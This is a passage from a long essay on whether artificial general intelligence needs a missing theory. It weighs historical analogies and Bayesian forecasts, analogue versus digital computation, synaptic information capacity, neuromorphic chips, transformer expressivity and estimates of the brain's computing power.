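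Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is still common. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), notes that people greeted the chess machine Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as first steps toward general AI.

Dreyfus's best example was machine translation. Engineers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years. The problem of choosing the right word from its context remained unsolved. Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved the many easy problems, leaving a few very hard ones.

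The first-step fallacy is reading too much into early success, and it is the same kind of mistake as reading too much into failure. People will climb trees whether or not trees reach the moon, so climbing one is no evidence that they do. But this lack of evidence doesn't show that the path is a dead end. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, concludes that there is no reason to think we are making progress towards AI at all, a conclusion that requires a further argument about what lies ahead.

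In a related debate among linguists, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued that neural networks' successes are more informative than their failures, because a success proves that some network can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the technology is immature. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replies that this holds only if the test can tell a real success from a false one, and that networks often pass by exploiting unintended shortcuts. Both points are right, so an observer needs to know a good deal about the test before learning much from either result.

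Dreyfus predicted that digital computers would make little headway at chess or Go, and none at translating ordinary language in context. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, mostly by searching a vast number of positions very fast, a method close to the brute-force counting that Dreyfus thought would stop making progress. Computers did not succeed at Go and translation until researchers turned to large neural networks. The chess programmers of 1965 were therefore developing an approach that eventually worked, while translation researchers, who relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, needed a different one. Yet Dreyfus had seen much the same pattern of early success and later difficulty in both fields.

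### How to tell whether a path continues

In 1926 the American engineer Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket. It rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees, yet it really was a step towards the moon. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the reason in 1903. A rocket that throws out exhaust at speed *u*, and burns fuel until its mass falls from *m₀* to *m₁*, gains a speed of

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

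A rocket must reach about 11 kilometres per second to leave the earth. If its exhaust speed is 4 kilometres per second, and we ignore gravity and air resistance along the way, it must start at about 16 times its final mass. That is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks as it goes. The rocket equation applies to both Goddard's small rocket and a large one, but no comparable formula relates climbing a tree to reaching the moon.

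Scaling laws relate a model's prediction error to its size, and they have held over a very wide range of sizes. But nobody has a formula for the level of prediction error that amounts to general intelligence, or knows whether any level does. This is a large gap in the argument for scaling, though it doesn't show that scaling will fail.

Without such a formula, we have to rely on weaker signs. Encouraging signs are that the same method keeps working as tasks get harder, that gains spread to tasks nobody trained the system for, and that forecasts turn out right. A discouraging sign is that each new difficulty needs its own fix, as happened in early machine translation. Slower progress is harder to interpret. Dreyfus himself asked whether AI was like approaching the speed of light, where each increase in speed takes more energy than the last, or like reaching for the moon from a treetop, and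 returns diminish in both cases. Anthony Oettinger, who built that first mechanical dictionary, was more hopeful in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), suggesting that slow progress may be "the normal price" of overcoming enormous difficulties.

### Flight, heredity and alchemy

The long search for powered flight ended for different reasons. In 1903 Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had $50,000 from the US War Department and an engine of about 52 horsepower, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac twice. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with an engine of about 12 horsepower. They had a better way to control the aircraft, and they had found better wings by testing some 200 small models in a home-made wind tunnel. They had no adequate theory of how real wings produce lift. Ludwig Prandtl didn't publish his until 1918. George Cayley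 had sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, but no engine then was nearly light enough to fly it. Flight needed new methods and a new resource, the light engine, but it didn't need an adequate theory first. Under the moderate claim, something similar is true of AGI.

Heredity is a better example for Deutsch. In the 1860s Charles Darwin crossed two kinds of snapdragon and counted 88 plants of one kind and 37 of the other in the second generation. That is not far from the three-to-one ratio expected if each plant carries two separate units of inheritance and one can mask the other. Darwin missed this explanation. Gregor Mendel published it in 1866, based on his experiments with peas, and biologists mostly ignored it until 1900. More money or more snapdragons would probably not have helped Darwin. But farmers had been breeding better crops and animals for thousands of years without understanding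 heredity. If building an AGI is like breeding livestock, the missing theory may matter less than it did to Darwin.

Dreyfus's comparison of AI research to alchemy is the most discouraging one. The alchemists could not turn lead into gold because chemical reactions rearrange electrons, while the identity of an element depends on its nucleus. Changing a nucleus typically takes around a million times as much energy, so a hotter furnace would never have been enough. Dreyfus notes that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy for chemistry and the deeper level of the nucleus. He also imagines an alchemist arguing, as AI researchers did in the 1960s, that nobody had proved there was an insurmountable hurdle.

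All three searches lasted a very long time, so no one could have told from their length which kind of problem each was. It is also easy to pick a comparison in hindsight that suits one's view. AGI does resemble flight in one important way, because nature provides a working example of each. Birds showed that heavy things could fly, and brains show that matter can think. Alchemists had no such example of lead turning into gold.

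### The years since 2012

By the strictest definitions, nobody had built an AGI by December 2026. After seventy years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance of success by the end of 2036, and the yearly version of Davidson's model, with N at 300, gives 2.6%. Davidson's combined forecast, which mixes several kinds of trial, falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. The yearly forecast also falls, almost entirely because fewer years remain before 2036.

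These figures would be the same if language models had never existed, because a year without AGI counts as a failure whatever else happened in it. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close machines are to AGI, because he wanted a starting point for people who would then add it. That evidence is now far too important to leave out.

The earlier comparison put the probability of a missing theory at 52% in 2012. Computers have since become far more powerful, so if computing power was all that was missing, AGI had a real chance of arriving. If the chance of failure between 2012 and 2026 was 0.70 in that case, but still 0.99 if a theory was missing, then the continued failure raises the probability of a missing theory to 61%, and in this respect the last 14 years are better evidence for Deutsch's view than the 56 before them.

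The estimate should also take into account what machines learned to do in those years, including writing, programming and proving theorems. If somebody who believed in a missing theory should have given such abilities a 20% chance of appearing without one, and somebody who blamed weak computers should have given them 60%, the probability of a missing theory falls from 61% to 34%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends mostly on the 20%. A defender of the strong claim who always expected machines to prove theorems without understanding anything could also choose 60%, which would leave the probability of a missing theory at 61%. Deutsch can't easily do that, since he offered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what such systems would never produce.

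This barely weakens the moderate claim. The transformer and reasoning models arrived during the same years as the additional computing power, so the machines' new abilities are what one would expect if AGI needs a few new methods and researchers have found some of them.

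## Digital and analogue computation

The long failure to build an AGI may be due to a missing theory or weak computers, but researchers may also have been using the wrong kind of machine. Nearly all AI runs on digital computers, which work with separate symbols, while brains use smoothly varying quantities such as voltages and chemical concentrations. If intelligence depends on those quantities, better programs and faster digital chips might never produce it.

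Some people hold that no digital computer could do what a brain does, which would contradict the universality of computation. Others hold only that an analogue machine could do it with far fewer resources. Mathematicians have studied the stronger claim since the 1940s and have found little support for it. The weaker claim is still an open engineering question.

### An abacus and a slide rule

An abacus is a simple digital device. Each bead is either up or down, and if one slips by a millimetre the user still reads the right number. A slide rule is an analogue device with two scales, on which each number's distance from the start is proportional to its logarithm. To multiply 2 by 3, the user lines up the 1 on one scale with the 2 on the other, then reads the answer opposite the first scale's 3. Adding the lengths adds the logarithms, which multiplies the numbers. The answer's accuracy depends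 on the engraving and the user's eyesight, and is usually about three digits.

Electronic digital circuits work like the abacus. They treat any voltage near zero as a 0 and any voltage near the supply voltage as a 1. Each component passes a clean voltage to the next, so small errors disappear before they build up. Errors in an analogue calculation accumulate, so if each of 1,000 steps makes a value 0.1% too large, the final result is about 2.7 times the correct value.

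Bournez and Pouly (2018), in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, explain that "analogue" originally meant computing by analogy, with a machine that behaves like the thing under study. In 1949, for example, the economist Bill Phillips modelled an economy with flowing water. In this sense even ENIAC, an early digital computer, was analogue. The dispute about AI concerns the newer meaning, computation on continuous quantities.

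The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the early digital computers, thought that the brain mixes digital and analogue computation. *The Computer and the Brain*, published unfinished in 1958, the year after his death, notes that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, which looks digital. But how often it fires can represent a continuous quantity, such as pressure on the skin, and the chemistry that makes it fire is also continuous. He estimated that the brain's signals are precise to only two or three decimal digits, far fewer than the computers of his day. He thought the brain gained reliability in exchange, because losing one pulse hardly changes a frequency, while losing one digit can make a number badly wrong.

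### What an ideal analogue computer can do

In 1876 Lord Kelvin suggested solving equations by linking mechanical integrators, devices that add up a changing quantity over time, as a car's odometer adds up speed to give distance. Vannevar Bush's group at MIT finished the first working machine of this kind, the differential analyser, in 1931. Claude Shannon, later the founder of information theory, worked on it as a student, and in 1941 he described an idealised version, the general-purpose analogue computer. It has a finite number of units joined by wires, and each unit supplies a constant, adds, multiplies or integrates.

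Two integrators in a loop are enough to produce a sine wave. Let *y* and *z* be two quantities that start at 0 and 1 and change at the rates

y′ = z,  z′ = −y

One integrator turns *z* into *y*, a multiplier reverses the sign of *y*, and the other integrator turns the result back into *z*. The only solution is *y* = sin *t* and *z* = cos *t*.

Shannon's original model of an analogue computer was weaker than a Turing machine, because it had to output the value of a function for time *t* at exactly time *t*. For example, it could not produce the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. Later researchers let the circuit settle gradually towards its answer, as a digital computer may take a while to finish, and proved that it could then compute the same functions as a digital machine.

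That left the question of speed. Computer scientists often count a problem as practical if a machine can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. It is hard to apply this test to an analogue machine, because its time is easy to squeeze. Take any circuit that follows y′ = f(y), and replace it with

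y′ = f(y) × z,  z′ = z

If *z* starts at 1, it grows exponentially, and the new circuit does in about 14 seconds what the old one did in a million seconds. But by then *z* has reached a million, and in a real machine some voltage or rotating shaft would have to represent that value.

*Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2016) solved this problem by measuring the length of the curve that the changing quantities trace out, which doesn't depend on how fast they trace it. With this measure, the paper proved that the later form of Shannon's computer can solve a problem in polynomial time exactly when a digital computer can.

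So working with continuous quantities in continuous time gives an ideal machine no fundamental advantage. An analogue machine could still need a thousand or a million times fewer resources for a particular job, because a constant factor doesn't change whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time. The proof also assumes that the constants in the circuit are numbers that a digital computer can work out, such as fractions, and the result is very different without that assumption.

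### Infinitely precise weights

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied networks with a fixed number of units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of the other units' values and the input, with sums below 0 set to 0 and sums above 1 set to 1. If the weights are rational numbers, these networks can compute whatever Turing machines can. If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can, given exponential time, answer every yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, including those that no Turing machine can answer.

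An example shows how this is possible. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But there is a number between 0 and 1 whose first digit is 1 if the first program stops and 0 if it doesn't, whose second digit does the same for the second program, and so on. A network with that number as a weight could tell whether any given program stops by reading off the right digit.

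Siegelmann and Sontag's construction stores an infinite list of circuits in one weight, one for each length of input. They write the list in base 9 but use only the even digits, which leaves gaps between the possible values, so the network never has to distinguish two almost equal numbers. It shifts the digits out one at a time until it reaches the circuit it needs, then runs it. About 1,000 units are enough, and all the other weights can be fractions. In polynomial time, the network can do only what a digital computer could do with a hint of reasonable length for each length of input. Siegelmann and Sontag think this is unlikely to be enough for the hardest routing and scheduling problems.

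The logician Martin Davis (2002) objected in *Precision and Turing-computability* that the weights in Siegelmann's networks are in effect inputs, so "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". Some of Siegelmann's later work fits this objection rather well. In UMass' *Super-Turing Computation*, she describes how she and two colleagues measured the information in the weights and found a series of levels between fractions and arbitrary real numbers. Networks whose weights contain more information can do more, as one would expect if the extra power comes from answers that somebody has already put into the weights.

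Another result in the 1994 paper makes the advantage even harder to use. A network that runs for *T* steps gives the same answers if each weight keeps only a number of bits proportional to *T*. A digital computer with those bits could therefore reproduce any run that ends. Siegelmann and Sontag reply, correctly, that the exact values still affect a system's long-term behaviour, but no one can run a calculation forever. Physical systems also don't seem to provide the unlimited precision that exact weights require. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments ever built, are accurate to about one part in 10^18, or about 60 bits.

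### What noise does

Physical quantities also fluctuate. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of typical noise reduces an analogue network to the power of a finite automaton, however precise its weights are and however long it runs. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but it can't check whether the brackets match in a string of any length, because there is no limit to how many open brackets it would need to track. Roughly speaking, noise blurs neighbouring states together, so the machine can distinguish only a limited number of states within a limited range of values.

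If the noise always stays below a small enough limit, an analogue network can still do anything a finite automaton can. But the most common model of noise, the bell curve, has no such limit. Maass and Sontag showed in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network with this kind of noise can't even reliably remember whether a long message began with a 0. At every step, the noise has some chance of erasing all trace of what came before. If that chance is 1%, then after 1,000 steps the first symbol changes the probability of any outcome by less than 0.01 percentage points.

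These theorems apply to laptops too, since a laptop has a finite memory and noisy transistors, so they don't show that brains are weaker than computers. Sooner or later a random fluctuation would flip one of the laptop's bits, but engineers can make the wait extremely long. In 1956 von Neumann showed how to build reliable digital machines from unreliable parts by using several copies of each part and following the majority. If each of three copies fails 1% of the time independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The theorems do remove the advantage that Siegelmann and Sontag found, because it needs infinite precision and any real machine has noise.

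### How many bits a synapse holds

In 1948 Shannon worked out how much information a noisy value can carry. If the signal varies with variance *S*, and the noise follows a bell curve with variance *N*, then one reading of the value carries at most

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

If the noise is 1% as large as the typical variation in the signal, then S/N is 10,000 and *C* is about 6.6 bits. Halving the noise adds only one bit. So a continuous value can hold very little information.

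Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the precision of real synapses, the connections between nerve cells. They used an electron microscope to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Stronger synapses are larger, so the team used size to measure strength. Sometimes the same nerve fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

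The differences were typically about 8%, while the largest synapses in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, each about 17% larger than the last. Since 26 is about 2^4.7, they concluded that a synapse can store 4.7 bits.

Shannon's formula gives a slightly lower figure. On a natural logarithmic scale, a 60-fold range is 4.09 units wide. If the sizes are spread evenly over it, their standard deviation is 4.09/√12, or 1.18. The standard deviation of the noise is about 0.083, so S/N is about 203 and *C* is 3.8 bits. This is lower than 4.7 bits because the 26 sizes overlap, so even an ideal observer would sometimes mistake one for another.

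The 2015 estimate came from only 17 pairs, and later estimates vary. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) estimated 4.1 to 4.6 bits for the same part of the hippocampus. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only 2 bits in a neighbouring region, and *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals and brain areas. The brain needs time to achieve even this much precision, because nerve impulses often fail to cross a synapse. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that transmits one impulse in ten would have to average over about 1,300 impulses, which takes 22 minutes at one impulse per second.

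Present AI models use numbers of about the same precision as a synapse. Developers used to store each parameter in 32 bits, then in 16, and now often use 8 or 4. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their parameters in 4 bits each, plus an 8-bit scale shared by each group of 32, for an average of 4.25 bits. A digital machine doesn't seem to lack any precision that a synapse has, and it can use more bits wherever a calculation needs them, as chips still do when they add up the results.

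Learning itself may not require synaptic strengths to adjust continuously. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) compared memory in model synapses that have only a few possible strengths with memory in continuous ones. When the model had about as many synapses as a real nerve cell, the two kinds stored similar amounts.

### Penrose and physics that no computer can simulate

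None of this answers the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks that the brain uses a physical process no computer can simulate. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some truth unproved. Penrose argues that a mathematician who understands the rules can see that the unproved statement is true. He concludes that no set of rules, and therefore no program, can capture everything mathematicians do. He expects to find the missing process in a future theory of quantum gravity, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes of protein inside cells. This goes further than the strong missing-insight claim because, if he is right, no theory of intelligence would let a digital computer, or an ordinary analogue one, do everything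 the brain can.

The main reply is that the mathematician can show only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and a computer can prove that too, as with Deutsch's example. Nobody could tell whether rules complicated enough to describe a mathematician's brain were consistent, and they may well not be, since mathematicians make mistakes. Turing had already said in 1947 that such theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that sometimes gets things wrong.

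The physics is doubtful as well. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in microtubules would last less than a trillionth of a second, far too short to affect a nerve impulse. Hameroff and his colleagues calculated a longer time, but it was still less than a thousandth of a second. Penrose could be right about the brain even if his argument from Gödel fails, but he would then need experimental evidence, and so far there is very little.

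### Mortal computation

The practical case for analogue hardware is much better. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. A digital chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which can take more energy than the arithmetic. An analogue chip can store each weight as the conductance of a small component, or how easily current flows through it. If the inputs are voltages, the current through each component is the voltage times the conductance, and when components share a wire, their currents add up. A grid of these components can therefore do many multiplications at once without fetching the weights from a separate memory.

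The low precision of present models makes analogue chips more likely to be useful. By Shannon's formula, each additional bit in an analogue circuit needs about four times the signal power for the same noise, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes about 256 times as much. A digital multiplier needs only about four times as many parts for the same change. *Recent Development in Analog Computation (2015)* therefore recommends analogue circuits for jobs that need little accuracy. However, that networks can work with 4 bits also counts against the idea that intelligence needs continuous quantities.

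No two analogue chips are exactly alike, and engineers usually try to correct for the differences. Geoffrey Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) instead describes machines that would learn to exploit the quirks of their own hardware, as brains presumably do. These machines could use very little power and wouldn't need such precise manufacturing. But the learned weights would be useless on any other chip, so the knowledge would die with the hardware, which is why Hinton calls this approach "mortal computation".

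A mortal machine could pass on its knowledge only by teaching another machine to imitate its outputs, a process Hinton describes as slow and painful. Digital copies of a model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from what all of them learned. Developers already train large models in much this way. In his 2025 lecture, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said that this makes digital networks millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

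A rough calculation suggests why the gap is so large. GPT-3's parameters come to about 2.8 trillion bits. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits per second, whatever the language. At that rate, passing on the parameters would take more than 2,000 years of continuous talking. This exaggerates the difference, since a good teacher passes on only what the student doesn't already know, and many of the bits are probably redundant.

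Hinton, one of the best-known advocates of brain-like hardware, concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. He also says that nobody has found a learning procedure for analogue hardware that scales nearly as well as backpropagation does on digital computers. Learning on analogue hardware may therefore need a missing insight, but AI on digital computers wouldn't depend on it.

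### Chips of 2025 and 2026

Most analogue chips avoid this problem by running networks already trained on a digital computer. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks (2025)*, a survey, explains that training on the chip itself is harder because small errors and drifting components disturb the weight updates. Even for trained networks, the circuits that convert between digital and analogue signals use up some of the energy saved. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware (2026)* presents a way to adapt a trained language model to an analogue chip without retraining all of it. Developers can then keep an exact digital copy, so the knowledge isn't lost when the chip fails.

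The AX100 chip from the Chinese company Anatrix sets up a matrix equation as an electrical circuit and reads off the answer once the circuit settles. According to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026), this took less than 100 nanoseconds in tests. Anatrix also reported that, in experiments, its method reduced the computation needed to update the parameters of two AI models by 92% and 56%. That is training, the harder job, but the models were tiny, with 2.93 million and 2.72 million parameters according to the Chinese trade site RFID世界网's *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026). GPT-3 is about 60,000 times as large.

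Other results are more modest. SK hynix, TetraMem and the University of Southern California built a chip from memristors, components whose resistance stores a value. Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, reports that the chip was promisingly efficient but did not show its full potential. TetraMem's newer MLX300 holds up to 64 million 4-bit parameters, and the company's target is 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt, according to *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026). EnCharge's target for its EN100 is 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion per watt, according to *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026). Nvidia's B200, a digital data-centre chip announced in 2024, performs about 9 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt at its peak. If TetraMem and EnCharge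 meet their targets, their chips would be roughly three to nine times as efficient as the B200. That gain would be useful, but a few years of progress in digital chips might bring about the same improvement.

Neuromorphic chips copy the brain's organisation, with many small units that keep their own memory and signal to each other only when necessary. Some are digital, although people often discuss them together with analogue chips. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, stores its weights in 8 bits and sends messages of up to 32 bits, according to *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity (2025)*. If a digital neuromorphic chip does well, that is because of its organisation, not because it uses continuous quantities.

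*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2 (2025)* describes a language model with 370 million parameters that ran on 24 Loihi 2 chips. In preliminary results, it was up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware (2026)* uses those measurements to estimate that keeping more of the units inactive would make the same system about 3.5 times as efficient at reading text and 5.4 times as efficient at writing it. Nobody has yet shown comparable savings on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

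Size may become less of an obstacle for analogue hardware. *3D-NAND-CIM (2026)* describes an analogue design that uses the kind of memory found in solid-state drives and fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimetre. At that density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 0.2 square metres of silicon, or roughly three full wafers. *Physical Foundation Models (2026)* proposes saving still more energy by building a single trained model permanently into analogue hardware. The owner could then never update the model, which is a serious drawback while developers replace their models every few months. But if these designs work, they will make present methods cheaper to run, which would support the incremental view more than either version of the missing-insight claim.

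## Parallel processing and the computing power of the brain

The brain's continuous quantities don't seem to give it an advantage, but the brain also differs from the computers of early AI research in that its roughly 86 billion neurons all work at the same time, while those computers did one thing after another. In the 1980s some researchers thought this difference explained why AI was doing so badly.

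### What extra processors can and cannot do

Parallel processing doesn't let a machine compute anything that a single processor couldn't. One processor can do the work of a thousand by taking a step for each of them in turn and storing the results, but it takes roughly a thousand times as long. That delay matters a great deal in practice, since an animal that needed eight minutes instead of half a second to recognise a tiger would be unlikely to survive.

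Extra processors don't always save much time either. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that has to happen in sequence limits the gain. If a fraction *p* of the work can be shared among *n* processors, and the rest can't be shared at all, the job runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 5 of those hours consist of steps that must run one after another. A hundred processors reduce the other 95 hours to 57 minutes, so the job takes about 6 hours and runs 16.8 times as fast. Ten thousand processors reduce the 95 hours to 34 seconds, but the speed-up is just under 20, and adding more processors can't raise it past 20.

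Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. People with more processors usually take on bigger jobs, and the sequential part often grows more slowly than the rest. For example, developers can make each layer of a neural network much wider without adding many layers.

### The 100-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to work out what kind of program the brain could run. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a picture and press a button in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds per step, that leaves time for only about 100 steps in a row. AI programs of the time needed millions of steps to do much less, so the brain must do a great deal in each step. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called this the most obvious constraint biology places on theories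 of thinking.

The argument was weaker when supporters of neural networks used it against symbolic AI. A University of Hong Kong philosophy course gives two objections. First, the number of steps depends on what counts as a step, since printing a document is one step for the person who clicks the button but many for the computer. Second, a symbolic program could also do many things in parallel. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar reply in 1988, quoted by Chater and Oaksford. They thought the constraint ruled out only the absurd idea that the brain runs its programs the same way as an electronic computer.

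The first objection is less convincing than the second, because a step in the brain can't be more complicated than what a neuron can do in 5 milliseconds. But the argument applies only to quick tasks, since someone who works on a mathematics problem for half an hour has time for about 360,000 steps.

The 100-step argument was a rather good guide to what would eventually work. AlexNet recognised pictures with eight layers of adjustable connections. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which must run in sequence, so it chooses each token in roughly a hundred large steps.

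The contrast between serial computers and parallel brains is now out of date. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor released in 2022, has almost 17,000 basic arithmetic units that work simultaneously, and developers connect tens of thousands of such chips to train one model. A chip has far fewer units than the brain has neurons, but each unit can start a new operation nearly two billion times a second, or about ten million times in the 5 milliseconds a neuron needs for one, so it can do the work of many neurons in turn. A lack of parallel hardware therefore no longer explains why AI falls short of general intelligence.

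### The steps a transformer has to write down

The design that makes transformers easy to train in parallel also limits them. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with realistic numerical precision, answering without writing out intermediate steps, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of components grows at most polynomially with the input's length, and each component does something simple, such as checking whether most of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits on any design that trains in parallel on a massive scale.

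One example is working out where five cups on a table end up after a written list of moves, each of which rearranges them. This is easy to do one move at a time, but most computer scientists believe that no circuit in TC⁰ can do it for lists of every length.

In practice this limit can be mild. One can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 moves and 20 for a million. A network with 96 layers might therefore handle any list a person is likely to write. The limit matters more for problems without a known shortcut, such as working out what an arbitrary program does in its first million steps.

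Reasoning models get round the limit by writing, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one and so adds another pass through all the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that a transformer can solve the cup problem, and anything else a finite automaton can do, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. But in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the transformer gains little when the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length. With no limit on the number of steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, according to the review *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). In the usual proof, the transformer carries out one step of the machine at a time, writing down the machine's state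 and the changes to its tape.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training might not find them. The success of reasoning models suggests that reinforcement learning finds at least some of them.

Present models don't seem to be short of sequential steps compared with people. A brain has time for 360,000 steps in half an hour, and a model with 96 layers passes through that many layers in writing 3,750 tokens. Later passes can look up some of the intermediate results of earlier ones, but the final layer's result reaches the first layer only through the chosen token, which carries about 16 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A brain doesn't have to reduce its conclusions to a word before it can continue. A better way of carrying conclusions forward might be a useful new method, though the theorems don't require one.

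Amdahl's law also limits how much extra chips can speed up one line of reasoning, because its tokens have to be generated one after another. Extra chips are more useful for running many lines of reasoning at once.

### Counting the brain's operations

Brains might still have far more computing power than machines. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several ways of estimating how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do everything a brain does. His main estimate comes from counting nerve impulses:

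1. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. Each synapse receives an impulse about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 impulses per second in total.
3. Reproducing the effect of each impulse takes between 1 and 100 operations. One is enough if an impulse just adds the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. The higher figure allows for complications, such as the way the effect rises and fades.

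Multiplying these together gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Many earlier estimates were higher because they assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Some can fire that fast, but Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 impulses per second would take more energy than the whole brain uses.

The range also has to cover the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. A simple model of firing takes up to about 13,000 operations per second for each neuron, or roughly 10^15 for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million operations per second for each neuron, or 10^17 for the whole brain.

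Physics sets a very loose upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are necessary at below 10%. He says that the science is far from settled, and that his estimates are of how much would be enough, which may be more than the minimum.

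In 2020 Carlsmith compared these figures with Nvidia's V100, which performed about 10^14 operations per second. The newer B200 performs 4.5 × 10^15 at 8-bit precision, a precision he guesses would be adequate. Nvidia rates its Rubin chip, presented in January 2026, at up to 5 × 10^16 at 4-bit precision. So a single current chip exceeds his central estimate and comes close to the top of his range.

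Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Storing the brain's synapses at 4.7 bits each would take between 59 and 590 terabytes. A B200 has about 192 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding that much data would take roughly 300 to 3,000 chips, even if one chip could do the arithmetic. According to Carlsmith, when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he couldn't store the synapses' strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

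### A deep network for one neuron

The estimate could be much too low if a neuron does more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites, the branches that receive most of the signals, can combine them in complicated ways. Beniaguev, Segev and London measured this complexity in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; final version in *Neuron*, 2021) by training artificial networks to imitate simulated neurons.

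Researchers began with a textbook neuron that adds its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. An artificial neural network with a single hidden unit predicted its impulses almost perfectly, to the millisecond. To do the same for a detailed simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when nearby parts of the cell's branch are already active. When the researchers removed this behaviour from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough.

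The deep network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 operations per second. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 operations per second, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

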